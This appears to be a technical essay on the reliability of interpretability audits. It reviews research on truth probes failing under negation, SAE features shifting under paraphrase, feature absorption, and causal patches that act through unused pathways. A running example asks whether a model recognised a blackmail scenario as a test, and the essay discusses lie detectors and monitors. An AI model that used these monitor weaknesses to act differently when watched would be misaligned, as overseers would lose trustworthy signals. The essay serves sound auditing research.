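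Some directions kept a meaning across corpora. The team sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-token pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce.

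Rewording the inputs would probably not have revealed that neuron 221's label was local, because a reworded question about the meaning of a song will usually land in the same region of activation space as the original. Only testing on the other corpora revealed this.

### Explanations that hold on familiar data

Explanations of a mechanism can be local in the same way. People often study a model by simplifying it, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most, and then explaining the simplified version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a version predicts what the original will do on new data.

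In one study, researchers trained small models to match brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, keeping only four dimensions. On bracket patterns that had occurred in training, the simplified model agreed with the original on close to 100% of predictions. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model deviated considerably. An auditor who trusted the simplification would have predicted failures that the real model does not have.

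Another simplification, in which the researchers made the model attend only to the token with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training. This error is more dangerous in an audit, because the auditor would expect the model to handle cases that it gets wrong.

The problem also appeared in code-completion models that Friedman and colleagues trained on Java. They simplified one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) at a time. For one head, when the task was to repeat a name from earlier in the code, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of cases in Java and as few as 61% in other programming languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so a change of data does not always break an explanation. The researchers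 suggest that a direction can account for little of the variation in familiar data and still matter on unusual inputs. If so, a circuit that explains 99% of a model's behaviour on the audit's own prompts may still omit a part that matters on other prompts.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Several groups have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, in the hope of detecting lies. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one of these methods on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested them on scientific facts. Probes using the last layer were right on 82.6% of the facts, but on only 40.8% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

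A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17%, because its readings would have stayed the same while the right answers reversed. The real probes scored higher than that but still did not succeed, so they were not simply ignoring the negation. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only slightly, to 52.6%.

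Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that builds negation into the training and needs no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every sentence. The sum is zero for a perfect truth probe, but also for a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it, since (1 − 1 − 0)² + 0² = 0. The trained probes were close to the second kind. In the last layer, they gave positive sentences 0.968 on average and negated ones 0.035, and their accuracy was about 55%. The method includes a normalisation step meant to hide the grammatical form, but it didn't work on these sentences.

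Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the fault lies more in the models than in the probes. For six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on their negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success meant only an area under the ROC curve above 0.5, so the trend is more informative than the count. The team also reports that probes trained on plain statements carried over to a different format, question answering.

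Their paper shows that beating a random baseline does little to show that a probe will pass this test. On statements about animals, probes on the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.50–0.58 on a copy with random weights. Despite this clear gap, probes on the trained model did not carry over to negations on two of the six topics.

### Small changes and sparse autoencoders

With SAEs, one changed token can be enough. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a search algorithm to find the most disruptive single-token change to a prompt, in two Gemma models and one Llama model. They measured the damage by concept overlap:

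overlap = (features among the k strongest both before and after) / k.

If 15 of the 50 strongest features remain in the top 50 after the change, the overlap is 30%. The search reduced the overlap to roughly 20–30%.

The attacks hardly changed the model itself. The researchers trained probes directly on its activations to detect properties such as whether a prompt was harmful or a review was positive. After the attacks, the share of cases these probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the properties were still detectable even though the SAE's description of them had changed.

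An attacker has to search for such tokens, but ordinary synonyms also had an effect. When the team replaced one word with a synonym chosen by a language model, the average overlap was between 66% and 73%. Yet none of the individual features they tracked, including the strongest ones for each prompt, switched on or off. An audit claim about one strong feature may therefore well hold when a word is replaced with a synonym, but a claim based on a list of active features ("secrecy, deception, evaluation") is less reliable, because about a third of the list may depend on a single word choice.

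Huang and colleagues explain part of this instability. They studied TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only the k highest. A feature just above the cutoff can drop out because another feature now scores slightly higher, even if its own score barely fell. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, features nearest the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

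Rare features were affected most. As the researchers raised k from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of features active on 0.5–5% of inputs fell from 0.645 to 0.497, while the SAE's reconstruction of the activations improved. The number of features in the dictionary made almost no difference. A random feature of the same frequency would score 0.05 or less, so these features still carry information about the text. But an auditor who finds a rare feature inactive on a reworded prompt can't conclude that the model no longer represents what the feature stands for. Checking the feature's score before the cutoff would help. Huang and colleagues also found a training method that raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points.

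The cutoff can't be the whole story, because related trouble appears in SAEs of other designs. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, gave models short sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives to the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" ought to remain when "yellow" comes before it. They measured the share that disappeared:

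lost share = (features active on the plain noun but not on the longer phrase) / (features active on the plain noun).

If 60 features are active on "shovel" and 45 of them remain active on "yellow shovel", the share lost is 0.25. Across 200 nouns paired with adjectives, Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how much the set of active features changed and how much people would say the concept had changed. A feature for shovels should stay active when "yellow" is added, even though the addition isn't a paraphrase, and an audit prompt contains many such incidental details.

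### True claims that fail

A signal can also change because the model interprets the new text differently. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered sets of true and false statements with typos, negation, unusual word order, or machine translation into French and Spanish. They trained fresh probes on each altered version, so a poor result could not come from a probe fitted to the old wording. On one set of simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but they separated true from false less well as the text became less predictable to the model.

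The researchers also asked the model directly whether each statement was true, and its answers got worse faster than the probes did. Some of the decline may come from changes that damaged the statements, since heavy typos and machine translation can lose meaning. Because the probes and the model's answers got worse together, a probe could track what the model treats as true and still fail a paraphrase test. A larger model does not necessarily prevent this. Bao and colleagues found more consistency under negation in more capable models, but Haller and colleagues saw signs that larger Llama models were more brittle under the changes they tested.

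In the office case, a paraphrase might remove the suspiciously convenient evidence of blackmail. The model may then stop interpreting the scenario as a test, and a good "test" feature should stop activating. That would not be evidence against the claim, which is about how the model interprets the scenario, because the auditor has held only the scenario itself constant.

A second sign of how the model reads the text, such as its answer to a direct question or a change in its behaviour, can help separate these cases. If the signal drops but the second sign doesn't change, the drop is evidence against the claim. If both change, that paraphrase is a poor test and the auditor can set it aside. The auditor should report how many paraphrases they set aside, because anyone free to discard failures can make a claim pass. A second sign may be hard to find for a suspicion that the model never expresses.

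### Shortcuts that pass

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a supposed truth probe might be detecting, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Paraphrasing a statement doesn't change how widely it is believed or how easily it can be verified, so no number of paraphrases would separate these properties from truth. In *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit for a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't recover either one separately.

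Invented company names would have this effect in the office case. A careful paraphrase of the scenario keeps the names, so a feature that tracks them might have strength 8 on every original and every paraphrase, giving W = 0. The result then depends on which inputs the auditor chose as examples of ordinary work that is not a test. If those examples use real companies, the feature might fall to 1 on them, so B = 7 and the false label gets a perfect score of 1. If they keep the invented names, the feature stays at 8, B = 0, and the label fails.

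## Specificity on negative inputs

In that example, the auditor's choice of non-tests to compare with the tests determined whether the false label passed. Researchers call inputs without the claimed property "negatives". A feature that represents "this is a test" should not activate on any of them, including those that look like tests.

### Recall, specificity and precision

The strength of a feature or probe is a number, so the auditor first picks a threshold above which it counts as active. Every input then falls into one of four groups:

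| | Input is a test | Input is not a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature active** | hit | false alarm |
| **Feature silent** | miss | correct silence |

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

specificity = correct silences / (correct silences + false alarms)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Recall is the share of tests on which the feature is active, specificity is the share of non-tests on which it is inactive, and precision is the share of its activations that occur on tests. Barez and colleagues instead use "specificity" to mean the degree to which an intervention changes only the behaviour it targets.

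People usually label a feature by reading the inputs on which it is most active, but those inputs can't measure the label's precision, recall or specificity. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes how OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI ran 60,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the five on which a neuron was most active. Those five can't measure recall or specificity, because both also depend on inputs where the neuron is inactive. They can't measure precision either, because GPT-4 wrote the label to fit them, and if the neuron is active on 600 excerpts, the label could fit those five and none of the other 595.

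To measure recall, the auditor has to select inputs because they have the property, whether or not the feature is active on them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) partly meets this requirement. Its method uses a language model to write ten new texts similar to ones that activate a feature, then counts how many of the new texts also activate it. The method leaves out texts that look nothing like the known examples.

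### Rare properties

Suppose the "test" feature has 95% recall and is active on 2% of inputs that are not tests. If half the inputs are tests, about 98% of the inputs that activate the feature are tests. If only 1 input in 1,000 is a test, that share falls to about 4.5%, because out of 100,000 inputs, the feature is active on 95 of the 100 tests and 1,998 of the 99,900 other inputs.

In general, if r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) and π the share of inputs with the property,

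precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

In this example, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be right. An auditor who reports precision has to state how common the property was among the inputs, or readers will apply the 98% to a setting where the true precision is 4.5%.

Showing that a false-alarm rate is that low takes a lot of negatives. The calculation that limits the miss rate for hidden behaviours applies here too, so a clean result on n independent negatives still allows a false-alarm rate of about 3/n at 95% confidence:

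| Negatives without an alarm | False-alarm rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a feature raises no false alarms on 100 negative inputs, that result is still compatible with 97% of its alarms being wrong when the property occurs in 1 input in 1,000. A single false alarm among n negatives raises the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. These bounds assume that the negatives are independent, so 3,000 prompts generated from 30 templates may provide little more evidence than 30 independent prompts.

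### Random negatives, hard negatives and counterexamples

Random negatives are texts sampled from a corpus or from ordinary user traffic. They show how often the feature would raise false alarms on similar traffic, but they are a poor test of its label. A feature that is active on 1 random text in 1,000 will be inactive on about 99.9% of random negatives under almost any label for something rare, so the labels "this is a test" and "sea shanties" would both give it a specificity of about 99.9%.

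Hard negatives resemble positive cases but lack the property. For the office scenario, they might include a chapter of a novel about an invented company, a news article about AI safety tests, and a real email thread in which somebody discovers a colleague's affair. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) used negative sentences similar to the positive ones and found that these exposed wrong labels more effectively. Automatic labels tend to be too broad, and random text rarely contains the cases that a broad label wrongly covers.

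An auditor can also study the feature and then write counterexamples to try to break the label. If they suspect that a feature labeled as detecting tests actually tracks fiction, they can write a short story that is not a test and a test that reads like an ordinary tax question. If the feature is active on the story and inactive on the tax question, the label is probably wrong. The share of counterexamples that succeed doesn't estimate the label's error rate, because the auditor was looking for failures. The auditor should report how many counterexamples they tried.

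These tests can give different results without either being wrong. Suppose the feature is active on 30% of novel chapters, and 1 input in 1,000 is a novel chapter. The chapters add only 0.03 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, which a company using the feature as a monitor might accept. But an auditor who wants to write that the model recognised it was being tested can't ignore those activations.

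### GPT-4's labels for neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons. Each label came with a score, the correlation between the neuron's real activity and the activity GPT-4 predicted from the label. The researchers sampled 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the neurons reached.

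For each label, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each into a sentence. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of these, which is their recall. The researchers then searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it. It did in 50% of cases, which is the precision. (The paper swaps these two names because it treats the label as predicting the neuron.) One neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

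These were among the best labels by GPT-4's own score, which failed because of the texts used to compute it. OpenAI's team used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If 1 text in 1,000 does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron is not active on "2001".

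GPT-2 XL is an old model, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so SAE features may well do better than 64% and 50%. But the scoring flaw would affect any model.

### Metrics that don't react to wrong labels

Even with suitable inputs, an auditor can choose a metric that hides a wrong label. For example, a neuron might be active on exactly the cats and dogs in a set of animal photos. The label "animal" would then have perfect precision, since everything that activates the neuron is an animal, and the label "dog" would have perfect recall, since every dog activates it.

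Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this into two tests of the metrics themselves. Both tests start with a label that fits a neuron and a record marking the inputs the label applies to. The missing-labels test removes half of the correct marks at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds wrong marks until the total number of marks doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change.

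Here is what happens to a perfect signal for a property present in 100 of 100,000 inputs:

| Metric | Correct marks | Half removed | Wrong marks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Specificity | 1 | 0.9995 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it falls when either precision or recall falls. Accuracy and specificity barely change because nearly all of the inputs are true negatives.

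Five of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues examined passed both tests: F1, intersection over union (hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms), correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall and precision each failed one test, and accuracy failed both. Balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, which many probing papers report, also each failed one test, and which one depended on whether the signal was used to predict the label or the reverse. The researchers attribute most of the failures to rare properties. When a property was present in more than 10% of inputs, almost every metric changed in response to the extra marks.

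Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed when half the sample was chosen for producing the strongest activations, the method OpenAI's team had used to score GPT-4's labels. The researchers also tried the metrics on neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron represents one category. On a scale where 1 means every correct label outranks every incorrect one, correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 when half the sample was chosen for the strongest activations.

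Even these five metrics only measure errors on the inputs tested, so a feature that responds to fiction can have an F1 of 1 for the label "this is a test" if the negative inputs contain no fiction.

### Features for reasoning

Several groups have looked for SAE features that represent reasoning. They compared text in which a model works through a problem step by step with other text, and picked the features whose activations differed most. Step-by-step text is also full of words like "wait" and "therefore", so these features could be responding to those words rather than to reasoning.

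Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used inserted words to test for it. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the words that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into the web text, and measured

d = (mean strength with the words − mean strength without them) / standard deviation.

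Between 45% and 90% of the features responded. This range is somewhat generous because it counts any statistically significant d of at least 0.2 and takes the best result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% of features passed 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect.

The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected and wrote non-reasoning text expected to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning expected not to. A false alarm counted only if the feature exceeded half of its maximum on real reasoning, and a miss only if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. All 248 features failed the test. Many activated on openers such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", regardless of what followed.

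This is good evidence that comparing reasoning with ordinary text doesn't by itself justify the label, but weaker evidence that no reasoning feature exists. Gemini had up to ten rounds to disprove each label, and because no label passed, the results can't show how often the procedure would reject a correct one. Ma and colleagues also note that a model may spread reasoning over many features, which a search for single features would miss.

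They offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cue words. Suppose an activation contains a cue of strength 1 along one direction, and the varied content of the reasoning, which also has a total size of 1 but is spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each. In their simplified model, the penalty for using features reduces every strength by a fixed amount, say 0.3, and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7, while less than 0.3% of the varied content (by squared length) remains. If real SAEs behave like this, a feature for suspecting a test would have the same problem, because staged scenarios contain their own cues.

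### One label, many features

An accurate label can still fail to distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. The experts' notes show that these features differed. Some were active in algebra, some in scientific text, and some predicted the words "are" and "were".

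Ordinary scoring can't reveal this, because it tests each label against one feature at a time. McCann proposes comparing a feature f with its closest neighbours. For each neighbour g, a judge sees the label of f and two texts, one that activates only f and one that activates only g, and picks the text that fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as ordinary scoring. McCann has not yet tried it on real features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a check for whole sets of labels that takes less compute. It looks for features that point in very different directions but have nearly identical descriptions.

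It is sometimes harmless for several features to share a label, since a model may well represent plural nouns in many layers. But an auditor who reports that "the test-recognition feature" was inactive should also report how many other features would fit that label and whether they were inactive too.

### Silence without absence

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports features that fail to activate on some inputs they should cover. The study used first letters because the right answer is easy to check. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word.

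A different feature, for the word "short", was carrying the information. Its direction was about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it was about five times as strong on that word. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

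They call this absorption, and it results from how SAEs are trained. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short". An SAE could represent the word "short" as s + t with two active features, but a single feature with direction s + t can reconstruct the activation equally well and lowers the sparsity penalty. This can happen whenever one property always comes with another, as "short" always comes with an initial S.

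Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active features. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly acts in its place.

In the office case, an SAE might have a feature for blackmail scenarios that also encodes "this is a test". The general "test" feature could then be active on many kinds of test but not on the one the auditor is investigating. An auditor who concluded from this that the model had not recognised the test would be wrong. A probe trained directly on the activations is a useful second check, because absorption happens in the SAE, not in the model. On the first-letter task, such probes did better than the features of every SAE in the study.

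### Signals the model doesn't use

A feature can have perfect recall, specificity and precision and still have no influence on what the model does. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with activations of three numbers. Input A produces (2, 0, 1), input B produces (0, 0, 0), and the later layers compute the output by adding the second and third numbers. The first number separates A from B perfectly, but if it is set to zero, the output is still 1 for A and 0 for B. If A stands for tests and B for ordinary work, the label "this is a test" fits the first number, but the claim that the first number caused the model to decline is false.

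Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL were accurate, and whether GPT-2 XL used those neurons as the labels implied. On prompts such as one asking for the capital of Canada, they patched selected neurons with values from a prompt about another country. If those neurons carried the location, the model should have named the other country's capital. On most tasks, patching the neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels changed the answer about as often as patching randomly chosen ones. Patching neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, but only when the researchers patched hundreds of them together.

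## Causal intervention and the model's own pathway

To show that a model uses a feature, an auditor has to change the feature and see what happens. The three usual interventions support different conclusions:

| Intervention | In the office case | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Give the "test" feature the value it has when the scenario looks real | The new value is sufficient to change the behaviour here |
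| Ablation | Remove the feature | The behaviour depends on the feature, given how the rest of the model reacts |
| Steering | Add the feature's direction to the activations | Someone can control the behaviour this way |

All three results describe the edited model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer where changing the activations makes a model refuse requests. The experimenter can conclude that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer contains the refusal mechanism, because the unedited model may refuse in a different way.

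### A patch that works by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can produce exactly the expected behaviour through a pathway that the unedited model never uses. A network with three internal numbers is enough to show how this happens.

One component of the network holds x₁ and x₂, and x₃ lies elsewhere. The value of x₁ tracks the concept, but the output doesn't depend on it. The value of x₂ is 0 on every input, although the output would change if it weren't. The real route is x₃, which also tracks the concept. The output is

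y = 2x₂ + x₃.

The experimenter takes values from a source run, where the concept is present, and patches them into a base run, where it is absent:

| Run | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base, x₁ patched | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base, x₂ patched | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base, whole component patched | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base, component patched along (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

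Patching along a direction v of length one replaces only the activation's strength in that direction:

patched = base + (v·source − v·base)v.

With v = (1, 1)/√2, the source (1, 0) has strength 1/√2 and the base (−1, 0) has strength −1/√2. The difference is √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), so y = 2·1 − 1 = 1, which is the source's output.

The component contributes nothing to y in either original run, yet by the usual standard this is a perfect result, and an experimenter would report that the component carries the concept to the output along v. The patch takes the difference between the runs from x₁ and uses it to switch on x₂. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like x₁ causally disconnected and one like x₂ dormant. They prove that an equal mixture of the two gives the strongest effect.

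An automated search might pick this mixture, though nobody would choose it by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answers as intended, and the training rewards that change regardless of which pathway produces it.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in GPT-2 Small using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone. The model should end the sentence with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The earlier work had also found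 that the MLP in layer 8, a block that processes each token separately, contributes little.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. Their main measure was the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, which is the logarithm of the odds between them:

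reduction = 1 − (gap after patching / gap before patching).

A reduction above 100% means the model now tends to assign the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. They also counted how often the model's answer switched to the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
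| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves much like the mixture in the small network. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, most of the patch's effect disappeared. Patching the whole MLP didn't shift the model toward the wrong name at all. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same kind of removal.

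In one experiment, the researchers trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the gap more than the original direction had. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the success of such a patch can't show that the real MLP had learned anything about them.

They expect the problem to be common wherever an MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations will vary with the signal because its input does. Some direction in those activations will also push the output the right way, because the output weights can produce a change in any direction. This is a general argument supported by two case studies, not a count across many models.

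In their other case study, on factual recall, patching along a trained direction could make the larger GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They also found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights, closely resembles this kind of patch in layers 20 to 35. This would explain why other researchers found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A company that only wants to change the answer may not care, but an auditor can't use a successful edit to show where the model stores its knowledge.

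### Checks on the route

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call the assumption at stake pathway exclusivity, meaning that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. The experiments on GPT-2 suggest several ways to test it:

- Patch the whole component. If one direction has a large effect and the whole component has none, the direction is suspect.
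- Remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output, and patch again.
- Compare how well the disconnected part and the remaining part separate the two kinds of input. In the small network, x₁ differs by 2 between the runs and x₂ doesn't differ at all.
- Repeat the search with random weights in the component.
- Find out which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read from it.

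Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model has computed at a token passes through it. The direction they found there had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Some of these checks would be hard for an auditor to repeat on a new model. No direction in GPT-2's residual stream was disconnected from all the later layers, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it had no effect on three heads known to copy names. An auditor would need to know which heads matter to do the same, and nobody has identified the ones that affect whether a frontier model commits blackmail.

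### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these cases as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. Natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. A test that treats such a part as suspicious may therefore reject true findings.

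They demonstrate this on a version of the small network, this time treating x₁, x₂ and x₃ as one component. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the real route. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives only 20% of the original effect. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

The 20% comes from using a vector with length less than one. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length one. Scaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives the patch its full effect, and the real route passes the check. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 reduces to the same vector, so it passes too. The check distinguishes the two only if x₃ lies outside the component, as it did in the table above. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check can fail, but for a different reason than they give.

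Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They judge a patch by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer that the proposed explanation predicts. The MLP direction scored about 4%, whereas their own work on another model reached around 85%. They would have reported the 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that a large reduction in the gap can be trivial. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap shrinks by about half, but the model still gives the same answer.

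That example doesn't describe GPT-2 well. GPT-2's average gap was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing that gap by 46.7% lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a real change even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component that moves the model halfway to a different answer matters.

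Wu and colleagues object that the experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The search could succeed by learning to return the source's answer, which would be little evidence of how the model recalls facts. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where the test used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

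Their deepest objection is that the same network can have more than one correct description. In the small network, let a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Then

2x₂ = √2a − √2b.

Under this description, the component carries two real signals. They contribute 1 and −1 in the source run and −1 and 1 in the base run, so they cancel in both. The patch changes only the first signal, and the total becomes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer x₁ and x₂ over a and b as a description.

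The two teams mostly agree on the measurements. In their own run, Wu and colleagues got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The teams disagree about whether the MLP contains two signals that cancel or no relevant signal. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no general definition of the true mechanism, and that their view depends on treating components such as MLPs as meaningful units. They still find cancellation unlikely, because it would have to occur in MLP after MLP and because random weights produce the same effect.

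I'd rely more on the random-weights result than on either side's geometric argument, because it shows that the patch can succeed when there is nothing to find.

 

Requiring high accuracy would have stopped an auditor from reporting the MLP direction, but it wouldn't be enough in general, since the patch in the small network gives the right output every time. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) think the debate is ultimately about what an explanation is for. If an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, a direction found by DAS can qualify whichever pathway it uses. But an auditor who writes that a model declined because of a feature is making a claim about the pathway the model used.

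### States the model never enters

Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote a later paper that comes closer to the original warning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods (adding the difference between two averages, editing through an SAE, and a version of DAS) all produced activations unlike the model's natural ones. In the small network, for example, patching puts the component in the state (0, 1), which no input produces.

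Such a departure is harmless to many claims if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. It can be misleading if it activates something that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a case in which the same edit works through a normally active unit for one input and through a normally silent unit for another. Each input produces four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units. The network answers "A" if the units' total is positive and "B" otherwise. The third unit computes

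max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is 0 on all natural inputs. The experimenter steers two B inputs towards A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Both answers change to A. For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the change goes through the first unit, which is also active on some natural A inputs. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it goes entirely through the third unit, which now has the value 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Someone who looked only at the answers would count two successes for the same mechanism.

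An edit can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces answer A in some contexts, but in others it produces an unrelated answer, C, that the unedited network would not give. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting how much the edited activations differ from natural ones.

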